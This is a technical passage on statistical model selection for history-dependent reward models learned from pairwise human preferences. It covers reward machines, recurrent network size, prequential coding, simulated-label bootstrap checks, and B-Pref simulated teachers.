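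A reward machine can also represent the false boredom with treasure from the previous section, which came from ignoring the labeler's random answers. It does this by using a second state to remember whether the last event was a T. This improves the fit exactly as much as the one-step window did, but with a smaller complexity penalty. Using the two-part code leads to selecting the false state from around 1,000 comparisons, when the full window usually still fails under BIC. The smaller penalty makes it possible to detect real memory with few labels, but it also makes it easier to adopt a false state when the model of the labeler is wrong.

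No penalty on the number of states can fix this, because the second state does improve prediction. Pohle and colleagues recommend a step-by-step procedure that uses the criteria as guidance and also considers what the states mean and how well the model fits. For reward machines, this means checking which events lead into a new state and which rewards change there. If a K triggers a state that raises the value of T, that state is plausibly a memory of a key. A state that follows every T and lowers the value of the next one may represent boredom, or it may be a poor model of the labeler's errors. If that state disappears when every machine, including the one-state machine, has its own rate of random answers, it was fitting those errors rather than representing memory.

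## Choosing the size of a recurrent network

A reward machine's states are discrete, so we can count them. A recurrent network carries real numbers from step to step, and we can't tell from the number of hidden units or weights how much of the past it uses.

### Why units and weights are poor measures

A single recurrent unit can record many different histories. For example, a unit that halves its value at each step and adds 1 at every K has, after ten steps, a different value for each of the 1,024 possible patterns of K and not-K. These values act as 1,024 separate states if the later layers distinguish them finely enough, but with coarser distinctions the unit remembers only the last two or three steps. A unit that adds 1 at every step counts the steps, so the reward can change at step 50 or at step 5,000.

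Counting weights makes memory seem to add too much complexity. The layer sizes that Early and colleagues list for their most accurate network imply about 5,300 weights, of which only about 350 serve its memory. With 500 comparisons, AIC would penalize those 350 weights by about 350 nats and BIC by about 1,100. Going from guessing to perfect prediction improves the log-likelihood by only 347 nats, so BIC could never select this network, however the labeler made the comparisons.

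Many of these weights also have little freedom to fit the data. Suppose the log-likelihood has curvature a in the direction of some weight, and a penalty on large weights adds curvature c. The weight then counts as roughly a/(a + c) of a free parameter, so if c is nine times a, ten such weights count as one. Early stopping has a similar effect, because these weights change slowly and training ends before they have changed much. A large network may therefore use no more memory than a small one.

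In *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks*, Li, Benna and Mattar (2025) object to AIC and BIC because the likelihood has no single peak, the same objection that applied to automata with a redundant state.

### Five tasks with known memory

Early and colleagues avoided the problem of choosing a size by designing tasks whose memory requirements they knew. In four of them, an agent moves around a square for 100 steps and earns reward in a treasure zone, but the recorded state contains only its position. The fifth is a modified version of Lunar Lander, a standard simulation of landing a spacecraft.

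| Task | What the reward depends on | Numbers to remember | Reward machine states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timer | Whether 50 steps have passed, when the treasure changes from −1 to +1 per step | 1 | 51 |
| Moving | Where the treasure zone is as it slides left and right | 2 | about 80 |
| Key | Whether the agent has visited the key zone | 1 | 2 |
| Charger | How long the agent has charged, up to 50 steps | 1 | 51 |
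| Lunar Lander | Whether the craft has spent 50 steps on the pad and should now hover | 1 | 51 |

The state counts follow from the task definitions and range from 2 to about 80, although one or two numbers are enough for every task.

Early and colleagues compared four models:

- The Markov baseline gives each step a reward on its own and adds up the rewards.
- The Embedding Space LSTM reads the whole trajectory and predicts its total reward from the final hidden state. The reward for a step is the change in the predicted total.
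- The Instance Space LSTM computes a reward from the hidden state at every step and adds them up.
- The CSC Instance Space LSTM does the same, but a "concatenated skip connection" also passes the current step straight to the layers that compute the reward. The hidden state then needs to carry only the past.

A program labelled each trajectory with its true total reward. The training data came from sets of 5,000 trajectories for each navigation task and 9,762 for Lunar Lander, selected to cover a wide range of outcomes. These are the mean squared errors on test trajectories for the Key task, averaged over ten training runs:

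| Model | Error in total reward | Error in reward per step |
|---|---|---|
| Markov baseline | 7.76 | 0.011 |
| Embedding Space LSTM | 0.36 | 0.010 |
| Instance Space LSTM | 0.49 | 0.002 |
| CSC Instance Space LSTM | 0.39 | 0.001 |

Memory cuts the error in a trajectory's predicted total reward by about 95%. The Embedding Space LSTM predicts totals as well as the CSC network, within the margin of error, but its rewards for single steps are hardly better than the baseline's. This matters because an agent trains on the single-step rewards. Comparisons depend only on totals, so held-out comparisons might not distinguish the two networks.

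The CSC network was the most accurate on average across the tasks. Agents trained with its rewards and hidden states came closest to the performance of agents given the true ones, and outperformed them on Timer and Lunar Lander. Early and colleagues suggest that the learned hidden states were easier for the agents to use, so an agent's success doesn't show that a reward model has the right memory.

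Lunar Lander also shows how failed training can look like too little memory. Many runs got stuck at a high error, while others of the same size got past it and improved rapidly. Early and colleagues reported only the best five of ten runs. Anyone comparing sizes with one run each could reject the correct size because of unlucky starting weights.

To test robustness, Early and colleagues swapped labels between trajectories on the four navigation tasks. On every measure except the reward error for Timer, they had to swap at least 30% of the labels before the CSC network did as badly as the baseline with correct labels. This is good evidence that the network can find a real dependence on memory despite label errors. The test doesn't show how often errors make the network find a dependence that isn't there, because every task needed memory.

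Early and colleagues gave every LSTM a two-dimensional hidden state because they knew in advance that no task needed more. With human labels, the size needed isn't known in advance. An LSTM also has a cell state of the same size, so each network carried four numbers from step to step, not two. On the Key task, the network used some of this capacity to record which of two starting zones the agent came from, which has no effect on the reward.

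The labels were also more informative than comparisons. A total on the Key task is a whole number below 100, so one label can carry up to 6.6 bits, while a choice between two segments carries at most 1 bit. Early and colleagues acknowledge that totals are easy to learn from and that people find rankings easier to give than totals. They leave comparisons and human labels to future work.

### Very small networks

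Psychologists face a similar choice of size when they predict a person's or animal's next decision from earlier ones. Li and colleagues used gated recurrent units (GRUs), which carry one number per unit, to study tasks in which the subject repeatedly chooses between options whose payoffs change. They used nested cross-validation with ten outer and nine inner folds, choosing the weight penalty, stopping point and starting weights on the inner folds. They then took the largest size that predicted significantly better than every smaller one.

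With five penalties and three sets of starting weights, the procedure takes 1,350 fits for each size. That is feasible because a network with one or two units has only about 40 to 80 parameters.

Most individual animals needed a network of one or two units, and mice on the hardest task needed one to four. These networks beat more than 30 handcrafted models at predicting choices. Li and colleagues also fitted networks to simulated agents with known strategies, and the best network had as many units as the agent had variables. The procedure can therefore recover the right size, at least with plentiful data from simple tasks.

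The networks needed 500 to 3,000 trials per subject before they outperformed the handcrafted models. The human participants had completed only 150 to 200 each, so Li and colleagues first trained a 20-unit "teacher" network on everyone's data, with each person's identity as an input. For each person, they then trained a small "student" network to reproduce the teacher's probabilities. This method reduced the data needed for one mouse from 3,000 trials to 350.

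The student networks for the human data did best with 5 to 20 units, which Li and colleagues attribute to harder tasks and richer thinking. But the teacher network also had 20 units, so the students may have needed that many partly to imitate it.

Li and colleagues warn that their estimate can be too low when data are scarce or a variable changes very slowly, and too high when the dynamics are strongly nonlinear. The significance tests also treat the folds' scores as independent, so the true error rate may exceed the nominal 5%.

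Most sets of comparisons are too small to fit a separate network for each labeler. An alternative is to choose one size for everyone. *AI-Discovered Cognitive Models Reveal Novel Insights into Human and Animal Learning* tried GRUs with 1 to 128 units, chose the size that predicted best for half the subjects, and reported its performance on the other half. This tests whether the choice carries over to new people, but assumes that the same size is suitable for everyone.

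### Predicting each label from the ones before it

Prequential coding, which *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) traces to Dawid in 1984, makes every label a test label. We fit the model to the labels so far, use it to predict the next one, record the log-loss, and refit:

L = −Σᵢ log₂ P(label i, model fitted to labels 1 to i − 1)

This method selects the model with the smallest total. L is measured in bits, like the length of a two-part code, but it doesn't require a separate description of the model because the receiver can repeat the same fits as the labels arrive.

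The labeler from the earlier example is indifferent between K-O-T and T-O-K but happens to favour K-O-T in seven of ten labels. A Markov reward predicts 50% for each label, so encoding all ten takes 10 bits. A model with memory can predict any percentage but has to learn it from the labels. For example, it might predict that label i favours K-O-T with probability (a + 1)/(i + 1), where a is the number of earlier labels that favoured K-O-T.

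| Label | Predicted chance of K-O-T | Preferred segment | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | K-O-T | 1.00 |
| 2 | 67% | K-O-T | 0.58 |
| 3 | 75% | T-O-K | 2.00 |
| 4 | 60% | K-O-T | 0.74 |
| 5 | 67% | K-O-T | 0.58 |
| 6 | 71% | T-O-K | 1.81 |
| 7 | 63% | K-O-T | 0.68 |
| 8 | 67% | K-O-T | 0.58 |
| 9 | 70% | T-O-K | 1.74 |
| 10 | 64% | K-O-T | 0.65 |

The total is 10.4 bits, so the Markov reward wins. The overfitted prediction of 70% throughout would have needed only 8.8 bits.

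If 73 of 100 labels favour K-O-T, the model with memory is clearly better, needing 87.3 bits compared with 100 for the model without memory. Predicting 73% from the start would have taken 84.1 bits, so learning the percentage added 3.2. A two-part code would use almost the same number, ½ log₂ 100 or about 3.3 bits, to state the percentage.

*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) uses the same subtraction to estimate the description length of a trained network. On a graph of the loss on each new label, this estimate is the area between the curve and the final loss. Blier and Ollivier (2018) argued informally in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* that the prequential code contains a description of the model. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) proves a version of this claim, in which the code's excess length over the final model's loss is an upper bound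 on the description length of the trained parameters. The paper measures that description length relative to the distribution of parameters that the training procedure tends to produce.

Prequential coding encodes each label using a network trained on earlier examples. It doesn't require counting weights, so a large network can have a short code if it learns from few examples. Blier and Ollivier used this method to encode the labels of MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, in 4.10 kilobits, about 2% of the length needed when guessing.

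Refitting a network after every label is too slow, so Blier and Ollivier retrain only at chosen points. With 500 comparisons, we could count the first 50 labels as guesses at 1 bit each, then fit the network after 50, 100, 200 and 400 labels and use each fit to predict the labels up to the next fit. This takes four fits for each network size.

We can use a simple model to estimate how strongly this schedule penalizes false memory. After n labels, p redundant parameters add about p/(2n) nats of loss on each new label. The added loss is p/2 in each of the first three predicted blocks and p/8 in the last, or about 1.6p in total. The six redundant parameters of a one-step window would therefore add about 10 nats on average, compared with an average net loss of 3 nats under AIC and 16 under BIC.

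The result depends on the training procedure as well as the network. A large network that makes confident errors after 50 labels will have a long code even if it predicts best after 500. The weight penalty should therefore be chosen separately for each fit, using only the labels available up to that point. Comparisons also have no natural order, so it's worth averaging the result over several random orders. Comparisons that share segments should stay in the same block.

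### Training for a short description

*Minimum Description Length Recurrent Neural Networks* (Lan, Geyer and colleagues, 2021) makes network size part of the training objective. The method minimizes the length of a two-part code whose first part describes every unit, connection and weight. Weights are written as fractions, so 2/5 takes fewer bits than 201/500. A step activation function adds 8 bits, while a linear one adds none.

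Ordinary training can't minimize this total because it adjusts only a network's weights and can't add or remove units. Lan and colleagues instead used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly makes random changes to networks and keeps those with shorter descriptions. Each search involved 125,000 networks over 25,000 generations.

One test used strings with some number of a's followed by the same number of b's. A network has to count the a's to predict where the string ends. Given 100 examples, the method found a network that made no errors on the test strings, and Lan and colleagues proved it correct for strings of any length.

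Lan and colleagues compared the method with 84 configurations of ordinary recurrent networks, with 2 to 128 hidden units. After training on 500 examples, the best of these used 0.51 bits per character, about twice the optimum of 0.26 that the short network achieved. The ordinary networks also had an unfair advantage, because they were chosen by their performance on the test set.

The method did worse with some small data sets. With 100 strings of balanced brackets, its networks averaged 1.11 bits per character, against 0.95 for the best ordinary network. With 500 strings, its networks did better, at 0.89 against 0.93. A penalty on size may have excluded useful memory when there were few examples, as BIC does. This problem would be worse with comparisons, because each one provides a single noisy label, while a string provides a fairly predictable label at almost every character.

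A network with a short description can also represent memory that would require many states in an automaton. In the Timer task, a reward machine with two events, inside and outside the treasure, needs 51 states. Its transitions and additional reward values take about 810 bits under the two-part code from the previous section. No model can save more than 500 bits on 500 comparisons, so the machine could never be selected under that code. A counter takes only a few dozen bits in Lan and colleagues' encoding, because it is one linear unit connected to itself. Someone who considers only automata could therefore wrongly conclude that a labeler who keeps count has no memory.

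### Counting the states of a fitted network

Another approach is to fit a network that is larger than necessary and count the states it uses. In 2018, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav did this for networks that accept or reject strings, using L*, the algorithm REMAP is based on, with the trained network as the teacher. For a reward network, L*'s table would hold the network's reward for each combination of beginning and ending, and beginnings with the same rewards for every ending would share a state.

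A network is a better teacher than a person because it can return exact, consistent rewards for any number of queries. Extraction also ignores information that the network stores but doesn't use. In the Key task, the CSC network's hidden states differed by starting zone as well as by key. If the starting zone doesn't affect the rewards, extraction merges the states that differ only by zone, leaving two.

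Deciding when rewards match is difficult because two real numbers are rarely identical. Suppose the fitted value of the treasure falls by 10% with every step after the key, so that the reward for T is 1 after K, 0.9 after K-O and 0.81 after K-O-O. With a tolerance of 0.15, K matches K-O, and K-O matches K-O-O, but K doesn't match K-O-O. The resulting states depend on which pair we merge first, and a smaller tolerance gives more states.

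Scoring the extracted machine on held-out comparisons is a sensible check. If a two-state machine predicts them as well as the network does, the network's other distinctions aren't needed to predict those labels. If the machine predicts them better, the network was probably overfitting. Without this check, the number of states describes only the network, which may have learned some of them from chance patterns in the labels.

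### Unmodelled structure and noise

Even a well-chosen network will leave some labels unexplained. These may be noise, or they may follow a rule that the network has not learned. *Random Exploration is Random* (Luo, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) studied 1,392 people who chose between two slot machines. After four instructed plays, each game allowed either one free choice or six. When people have six choices left, trying the less familiar machine can improve later choices, and their first free choice is harder to predict than when they have only one. Luo and colleagues asked whether this extra variability was random or only looked random because the model was too simple.

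One study compared a three-parameter logistic model with seven types of neural network, most of them recurrent or transformer models. Networks given each participant's identity had a log-loss 31% to 39% lower than a constant guess, compared with 22% lower for the logistic model. The 31% reduction came from a GRU with two hidden units, which therefore achieved more than half of the best network's improvement over the logistic model.

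| Data | One choice: logistic | One choice: networks | Six choices: logistic | Six choices: networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All games, fitted to individuals | 79.9% | 81.9% | 73.7% | 75.9% |
| First game only | 88.1% | 82.8% | 76.7% | 75.3% |

The networks improved predictions for both kinds of game by about two points, so the gap between the two kinds stayed at about six points. Passing information from one game to the next did not close the gap either. Luo and colleagues conclude that the limits of simple models cannot fully explain the extra variability, which is consistent with real randomness.

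The results for first games are weaker evidence. The networks were less accurate than the logistic model in both conditions, and the gap narrowed only because the networks lost more accuracy in the one-choice games. Luo and colleagues interpret the smaller gap as a sign that the networks found some structure in the six-choice games. But using one game per person left only about 1,100 games for training and 140 for testing, so overfitting or chance could explain the result.

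For a reward model, a gain in held-out prediction reveals structure that the simpler model missed, but the remaining error does not measure label noise alone, because it may also include the effects of unrecorded variables. Luo and colleagues mention gaze, fidgeting and boredom, which no network could infer from the choices and rewards alone. The networks' gain also can't be attributed to memory alone, because the logistic model already used the earlier rewards and the networks could combine them in more complicated ways.

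People also made these choices for their own reward, after seeing the results of earlier plays. A labeler who compares two recorded segments has a different task, and may be either more or less consistent than they were.

Asking a labeler about the same pair twice measures noise more directly. If two independent answers disagree 39% of the time, no model can average better than −0.58 nats on that pair, so a model that reaches −0.60 has little room to improve. Luo and colleagues note that earlier experiments with repeated games found some consistent variability and a large unexplained remainder, and that repeating a game doesn't control for what happened between the repetitions. A labeler may also remember the first answer and repeat it, which would make the labels look less noisy than they are.

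## Synthetic labels from a known Markov reward as a check on the whole procedure

The false selection rates given so far come from formulas, and preference data often break the conditions behind them. For a recurrent network, we also lack a reliable parameter count to put into a formula. We can measure the rate more directly by running the whole selection procedure on synthetic labels that a program generates from a Markov reward, so we know the labels contain no memory. Whenever the procedure selects a history window, a second automaton state or a recurrent network on these labels, we count a false selection.

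### Repeating the selection on labels without memory

1. Run the selection on the human labels. Note which memory size wins and the gain, meaning how far the best model with memory beats the best Markov model on the score that the procedure uses.
2. Fit the best Markov model to all N human labels, including the labelers' rate of random answers.
3. Take the same pairs of segments that people compared. For each pair, calculate the fitted model's probability for each segment and draw a new label with that probability.
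4. Rerun the entire selection on the new labels, including the data splits, the tuning, the stopping rule and the full list of memory sizes.
5. Record whether memory won and how large the gain was.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5, for example 200 times.

The share of these replicates in which the procedure selects a model with memory estimates the false selection rate. If b of the R synthetic gains are at least as large as the gain on the human labels, the p-value for the human gain is (b + 1)/(R + 1).

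Suppose we have 500 comparisons and use the fitted log-likelihood to compare a one-step window with a Markov reward. With three events, the window's gain over the Markov reward averages about 3 nats across 200 sets of synthetic labels, and exceeds 6.3 nats in about 10 of them. A gain of 14 nats on the human labels would almost certainly exceed all 200 synthetic gains, giving a p-value of 1/201, or 0.5%. The true chance of a gain that large under a Markov reward is below 0.01%, but 0.5% is the smallest p-value that 200 replicates can give.

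Step 4 is the easiest to get wrong. Tuning the weight penalty once on the human labels and reusing it for the replicates, or testing only the window length that won, leaves out some of the chances that the real procedure had to find a spurious pattern. With the context tree, for example, testing only the winning event in each replicate would estimate AIC's 11% false-positive rate for a single event instead of the higher rate for the whole search.

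### Why simulation works where chi-squared tables fail

Statisticians call this method a parametric bootstrap because it simulates new data from a fitted model instead of resampling the old data. Quantargo's *mxParametricBootstrap* documents a function in a statistical package that simulates data from the smaller model, frees the extra parameters, and fits the larger model to each simulated data set.

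The bootstrap gives the distribution of the gain under the conditions of the actual analysis, whereas a chi-squared table gives it under ideal conditions. If a three-step window has 80 parameters and only 140 labels, it overfits the synthetic labels as badly as the human ones. If the fit picks the best of 56 transition tables, it repeats that search in every replicate. Early stopping and failed training runs also recur, so the analyst doesn't have to work out their effects in advance.

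This still assumes that the distribution of gains is similar under the labeler's true Markov reward, which we don't know, and the estimate we generate labels from. In an ordinary regression with many labels, the distribution doesn't depend on the reward. In other settings it may, so it's worth generating labels from several Markov rewards that fit the human labels about equally well and reporting the highest false selection rate.

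The synthetic labels also need the same dependence as the human ones. If the 500 human labels are really 250 answers given twice, as in the earlier example, a gain of 14 nats would look practically impossible under a program that draws 500 independent labels. Drawing 250 labels and copying each one doubles every gain, and about 3% of the replicates then reach 14 nats by chance.

### How many replicates

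With R replicates and a true false selection rate α, the standard error of the estimated rate is

√(α(1 − α)/R)

For a rate of 5% and 200 replicates, the standard error is about 1.5 percentage points, so the estimate will usually fall between 2% and 8%. That is precise enough to tell 6% from 29%, but not 5% from 7%. With 400 replicates, the default in *mxParametricBootstrap*, the standard error falls to 1.1 points.

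The nested cross-validation described earlier takes 320 fits, so 200 replicates take 64,000. This is manageable when each fit is a small logistic regression. If each fit is a recurrent network that trains for a minute, the fits would take about 44 days on one machine, although the replicates can run in parallel.

We need far fewer synthetic gains to establish a clear negative result. We can stop if 5 of the first 20 exceed the human gain, because that would happen only about once in 400 attempts if the true p-value were 5%.

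### Labels from a reward with known memory

The same method can measure power, which is how often the procedure selects memory when the true reward depends on history. We generate labels for the same pairs from a history-dependent reward, with the same noise, and run the whole selection again. We can use the rewards from the five known-memory tasks of Early and colleagues.

We have to decide how strong the memory in the synthetic labels should be. Generating them from the memory model fitted to the human labels tends to make it too strong. In the example with 500 comparisons, a gain of 14 nats from six extra parameters includes about 3 nats of fitted noise. In new labels drawn from that fitted model, the full 14 nats are real signal, and refitting adds another 3 nats of noise. BIC would select the one-step window about 35% of the time on these labels, but only 18% of the time if the real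 gain were 11 nats.

A better approach is to fix several memory strengths in advance and find the weakest one that the procedure detects reliably. This is much more informative than reporting only that the procedure found no memory. With 500 comparisons, AIC reaches 80% power when about 12% of them show the usual 73% preference but a Markov reward must predict 50%. BIC reaches the same power when about 39% do.

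*Time-resolved dynamic computational modeling of human EEG recordings* took a similar precaution with models of brain signals. It ran simulations at settings where the competing models' predictions were especially similar, with correlations of about 0.93, so that its estimate of how well the models could be distinguished would be conservative.

Psychologists have studied the choice between fitted and preset parameters more systematically. Wagenmakers, Ratcliff and colleagues introduced a two-way bootstrap in *Assessing model mimicry using the parametric bootstrap* (2004). They simulate data from each of two models, fit both models to every simulated data set, and check which model's simulations give differences in fit closer to the observed one. Navarro, Pitt and Myung call the same idea of fitting each model to the other's data "landscaping" in *Assessing the Distinguishability of Models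 and the Informativeness of Data*.

The documentation of *pbcm*, a software package for this method, compares a straight line with a parabola on 100 noisy points. The line's squared error is lower by 0.69. This difference is closer to the differences in data simulated from the line than to those in data simulated from the parabola, so the method selects the line.

The "data-informed" variant gets the parameters for each simulation by drawing a random sample of the observations with replacement and refitting the model to it. *Multi-model mimicry for model selection according to generalised goodness-of-fit criteria* (2019) explains that this prevents the result from depending heavily on one parameter estimate. The "data-uninformed" variant draws parameters from ranges set in advance.

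*Multi-Model Comparison Using the Cross-Fitting Method* (Schultheis and Naidu, 2014) tested the data-informed and data-uninformed variants of cross-fitting on three models of forgetting, under 54 combinations of noise, amount of data, thoroughness of fitting and number of simulations. The data-informed variant rarely did better than choosing the best-fitting model, and often did worse. Only the data-uninformed variant corrected for complexity.

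A likely reason is that a flexible model fitted to the data can reproduce them whether or not it is correct, so the two sets of simulations look alike. This weakens the case for using fitted memory models to measure power. The problem matters less for the false selection rate, because that check uses only the Markov simulations, and a Markov reward over three events has only two free parameters.

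### A table of true and selected memory

Running the check for several true memory sizes gives a recovery table. Wilson and Collins (2019), in *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data*, call this table a confusion matrix and recommend making one before trusting any comparison of models. The table below shows what to expect for windows of 0, 1 and 2 steps with 500 comparisons. It uses large-sample formulas instead of simulations and assumes that one comparison in five depends on memory, with the usual 73% preference. In the last two rows, a window shorter than two steps captures none of the memory.

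| True window | Criterion | Selects k = 0 | Selects k = 1 | Selects k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 0 | AIC | 94% | 6% | 0.2% |
| k = 0 | BIC | over 99.9% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| k = 1 | AIC | 3% | 96% | 1% |
| k = 1 | BIC | 82% | 18% | under 0.1% |
| k = 2 | AIC | 57% | 2% | 40% |
| k = 2 | BIC | over 99.9% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

AIC usually detects one step of memory but misses two steps more often than not, even though both affect the labels equally strongly. AIC selecting a Markov reward here is therefore good evidence against one-step memory of this strength but weak evidence against two-step memory. BIC selecting a Markov reward is almost no evidence against either.

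A recovery table can also show that a procedure detects memory without identifying its form. In *Evaluating the Bayesian causal inference model of intentional binding through computational modeling*, AIC generally separated Bayesian models of perception from other kinds but was less successful at distinguishing the Bayesian models from each other. A recovery table for reward models should therefore have separate rows for a window, a two-state machine and a counter, instead of a single row for memory.

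### Matching the noise

The check would be too easy if each synthetic label simply went to the segment with the higher Markov score. A Markov model can reproduce every such label, and scaling up its rewards brings its log-likelihood arbitrarily close to zero. Adding memory then can't improve the fit enough to matter, so AIC and BIC would never select it, however often they do so on real labels. If network training is stopped early, the larger network might fit better because its predictions become confident faster, but we wouldn't learn from that what happens with noisy labels either.

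Noise affects power even more. The standard way to control it is to multiply every score in the Bradley–Terry model by a factor β. With β = 0 the labeler chooses at random, and as β grows the labeler approaches perfect consistency. This table again uses 500 comparisons, one in five of which depends on one step of memory.

| β | Preference on those comparisons | Real gain from memory | Power of AIC | Power of BIC |
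|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 3 nats | 44% | under 1% |
| 1 | 73% | 11 nats | 97% | 18% |
| 2 | 88% | 33 nats | over 99% | about 99% |

If the synthetic labels are twice as consistent as the human ones, they can make a procedure with hardly any power look nearly perfect. Wilson and Collins found the same problem with five models of people choosing between two slot machines. They simulated 1,000 choices from each model, selected a model by BIC, and repeated this 100 times. BIC selected the most complex model for only 30% of the data sets that model had generated. Raising the minimum β from 0 to 1 made the models much easier to tell apart.

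They recommend simulating with parameters in the range obtained by fitting the real data. *Altered Perception of Environmental Volatility During Social Learning in Emerging Psychosis* simulated 56 participants, the same number as in the real data, with the decision noise estimated from those participants. *Effects of experiencing the COVID-19 pandemic on optimistically biased belief updating* also used participants' fitted parameters, and recovered nearly all of its 12 models. *Estimation-uncertainty affects decisions with and without learning opportunities* instead drew parameters from a broad range for 200 virtual participants per model. A broad range avoids relying on one estimate, but averaging the results across it may hide poor recovery at the noise level of real people.

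For a Bradley–Terry reward, we don't need to estimate β separately, because the scale of the fitted rewards already includes it. But a large Markov network fitted to a few hundred labels is often overconfident, which makes labels drawn from it too consistent. We can correct this by multiplying all its rewards by a single factor, chosen so that the rescaled rewards predict held-out human labels as well as possible. Afterwards, a refitted Markov model should score about the same on held-out synthetic labels as on held-out human ones.

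### Simulated teachers and what their errors look like

Human labels depart from the Bradley–Terry model in more ways than β can represent. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) tests preference-based algorithms against several of these departures using simulated labelers, called teachers. *Advances in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes B-Pref as the first benchmark to evaluate these algorithms consistently without expensive human feedback, and later work such as *RIME* (2024) reuses its teachers.

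Each teacher has a known Markov reward and labels a pair in four steps:

1. If both segments' total rewards fall below a threshold, the teacher skips the pair.
2. If the two totals differ by less than another threshold, the teacher declares a tie, which counts as half a vote for each segment.
3. Otherwise, the teacher chooses a segment according to the Bradley–Terry model with factor β. The score for this step multiplies the reward by γ for every step before the end of the segment, so with γ below 1, recent events count more.
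4. The teacher then flips the answer with probability ε.

The standard tests start from a perfect teacher, called Oracle, and change one setting at a time. Every reward is Markov, so any memory in a model fitted to these labels is false. As the table shows, this false memory can have causes other than chance.

| Teacher | Change from Oracle | Can it look like memory? |
|---|---|---|
| Stoc | β = 1 | No, if the fitted model uses the same formula |
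| Mistake | Flips 10% of answers | Yes, as boredom with repeated events |
| Equal | Declares ties | Yes, as a growing taste for repeated events |
| Skip | Drops pairs with low totals | Not by itself, but it can hide what kind of memory a labeler has |
| Myopic | γ = 0.9 | Yes, as a preference about order |

A Mistake teacher flips 10% of its answers, which is equivalent to answering at random 20% of the time, twice the rate Christiano and colleagues assumed. If it values treasure, it prefers one T to none 90% of the time, and it prefers three T's in a row to none just as often. It therefore falsely appears bored with treasure, as in the earlier case but more strongly. Under the plain logistic formula, a one-step window fits both preferences by giving a reward of 2.2 to the first T and nothing to a T that follows a T, while a Markov reward can't fit both.

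If the data contain equal numbers of the two comparisons, this false memory gains 0.056 nats per comparison, or 28 nats at N = 500. BIC requires a gain of only 18.6 nats, so even BIC would usually select it. The remedy is again to fit the error rate in every model.

Suppose a labeler values each T at 1 but can't distinguish totals that differ by less than 1.5. The labeler then calls one T against none a tie but clearly prefers three T's to none. If 10% of the clear answers are wrong, a one-step window can fit the labels by assigning 0 to the first T and 1.1 to every T that follows a T. With equal numbers of both comparisons, the gain is about 13 nats at N = 500, which is enough for AIC but not for BIC. With such a labeler, every model needs a parameter for the smallest difference the labeler can detect.

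In B-Pref, Lee and colleagues set the thresholds for both ties and skips to 10% of the average reward that the current agent collects over the length of a segment. The thresholds rise as the agent improves, so a pair that would have received a clear answer early in training may become a tie later. Synthetic labels should follow the same schedule if human labelers become more demanding in this way.

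Exact ties can also bias the labels when rewards are discrete. Lee and colleagues' formula for a perfect teacher labels the first segment as preferred only if its total is strictly higher, so every exact tie goes to the second. If the program always lists T-O-K first and K-O-T second, its labels will always favour having the key first. Randomising the order of each pair prevents this.

Whether a B-Pref teacher skips a pair depends on the segments, not on the answer the teacher would have given. Dropping skipped pairs therefore doesn't bias a correct regression, but it may remove the most informative comparisons. In the key example, the labeler who requires a key would skip the pair O-O-T and O-O-O because both have a total of 0. Without that comparison, the one-step window can fit the remaining comparisons in the example as well as the true two-state machine does, by wrongly rewarding any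 T directly after an O.

The Myopic teacher gives the last step a weight of 1 and the step before it 0.9. In the 50-step segments that B-Pref uses for its walking tasks, the last ten steps account for 65% of the total weight. If T is worth 1, K-O-T scores 1 and T-O-K scores 0.81. Although the difference is only 0.19, this teacher prefers K-O-T every time because it makes no random errors. A Markov reward with equal weights still predicts 50%.

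A history window can imitate this weighting in segments of any length. Suppose a one-step window adds f(current event) − f(previous event) to the reward at each step, where f is any value attached to an event. Over the segment, these terms sum to f(last event) − f(first event), because the rest cancel. This gives the last event extra weight and the first event less, without any memory of the events in between. A recurrent network that counts steps can reproduce the whole pattern of weights. The transformer of Kim and colleagues has explicit weights for this, so it can fit such a teacher without its history-dependent reward.

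Combining settings can change these results. Lee and colleagues point out that such combinations are easy to create. Their tie rule compares unweighted totals, so a teacher that is both Equal and Myopic would call K-O-T and T-O-K a tie, since each contains one T. That pair would then no longer show an apparent preference about order.

It therefore makes sense to run the check with more than one simulated labeler. Labels from the plain Bradley–Terry model show how often the procedure finds memory by chance alone. Labels that also include mistakes, ties and recency effects, at the rates the human data suggest, show how much those habits could raise that rate. If they raise it a lot, the fitted models need parameters for them.

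### How much of the selected memory is false

The false selection rate is the probability of selecting a model with memory when the labeler has none. The reverse, the probability that the labeler has no memory when a model with memory has been selected, can be very different. Wilson and Collins convert one into the other with Bayes' rule and call the result an inversion matrix. In their noisier slot-machine simulations, BIC usually failed to select the most complex model for data that model had generated, but when BIC did select it, the probability that it had generated the data was 97%. BIC always selected the simplest model, which presses buttons at random, for that model's own data. But when BIC selected the simplest model, the probability that it had generated the data was only 54%, because BIC also chose it for noisy data from the other models. Both percentages assume that the five models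 are equally common.

For memory, let π be the share of data sets whose labels really depend on history. Then

false share = α(1 − π) / (α(1 − π) + power × π)

Suppose π is 30% and the power is 80%. Of 1,000 data sets, 300 depend on history, and the procedure selects memory in 240 of them. The other 700 are Markov. With α = 0.29, the rate for a single 500/100 split, the procedure also selects memory in 203 of these, so 46% of its 443 selections of memory are false. With α = 0.06, the rate when memory must win by one standard error, it selects memory in only 42 of the 700, so 15% of its 282 selections of memory are false.

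The 30% is an assumption chosen for illustration and not an estimate from data. The result depends heavily on it:

| Share of data sets that depend on history | False share at α = 0.29 | False share at α = 0.06 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 77% | 40% |
| 30% | 46% | 15% |
| 50% | 27% | 7% |

Assuming a power of 80% also overstates the benefit of the stricter rule. In the earlier example, requiring a lead of one standard error reduced the power of a single split from 76% to 38%. With those figures and π = 30%, the false share falls only from 47% to 27%. Six-fold cross-validation, with a false selection rate of 7% and power of at least 95%, reduces it to about 15%. Better use of the same labels can therefore remove false selections without losing the true ones that a stricter threshold also removes.

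These shares average over all selections, narrow and decisive. Memory selected by a fraction of a nat is more likely than average to be false, and memory selected by a margin larger than all 200 synthetic gains is less likely to be due to chance. The formula also counts only chance selections as false. If many Markov labelers make mistakes or weight recent steps more, and the fitted models don't allow for this, α is higher than 0.29 or 0.06, and the false share is higher too.

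### What the Markov model leaves out

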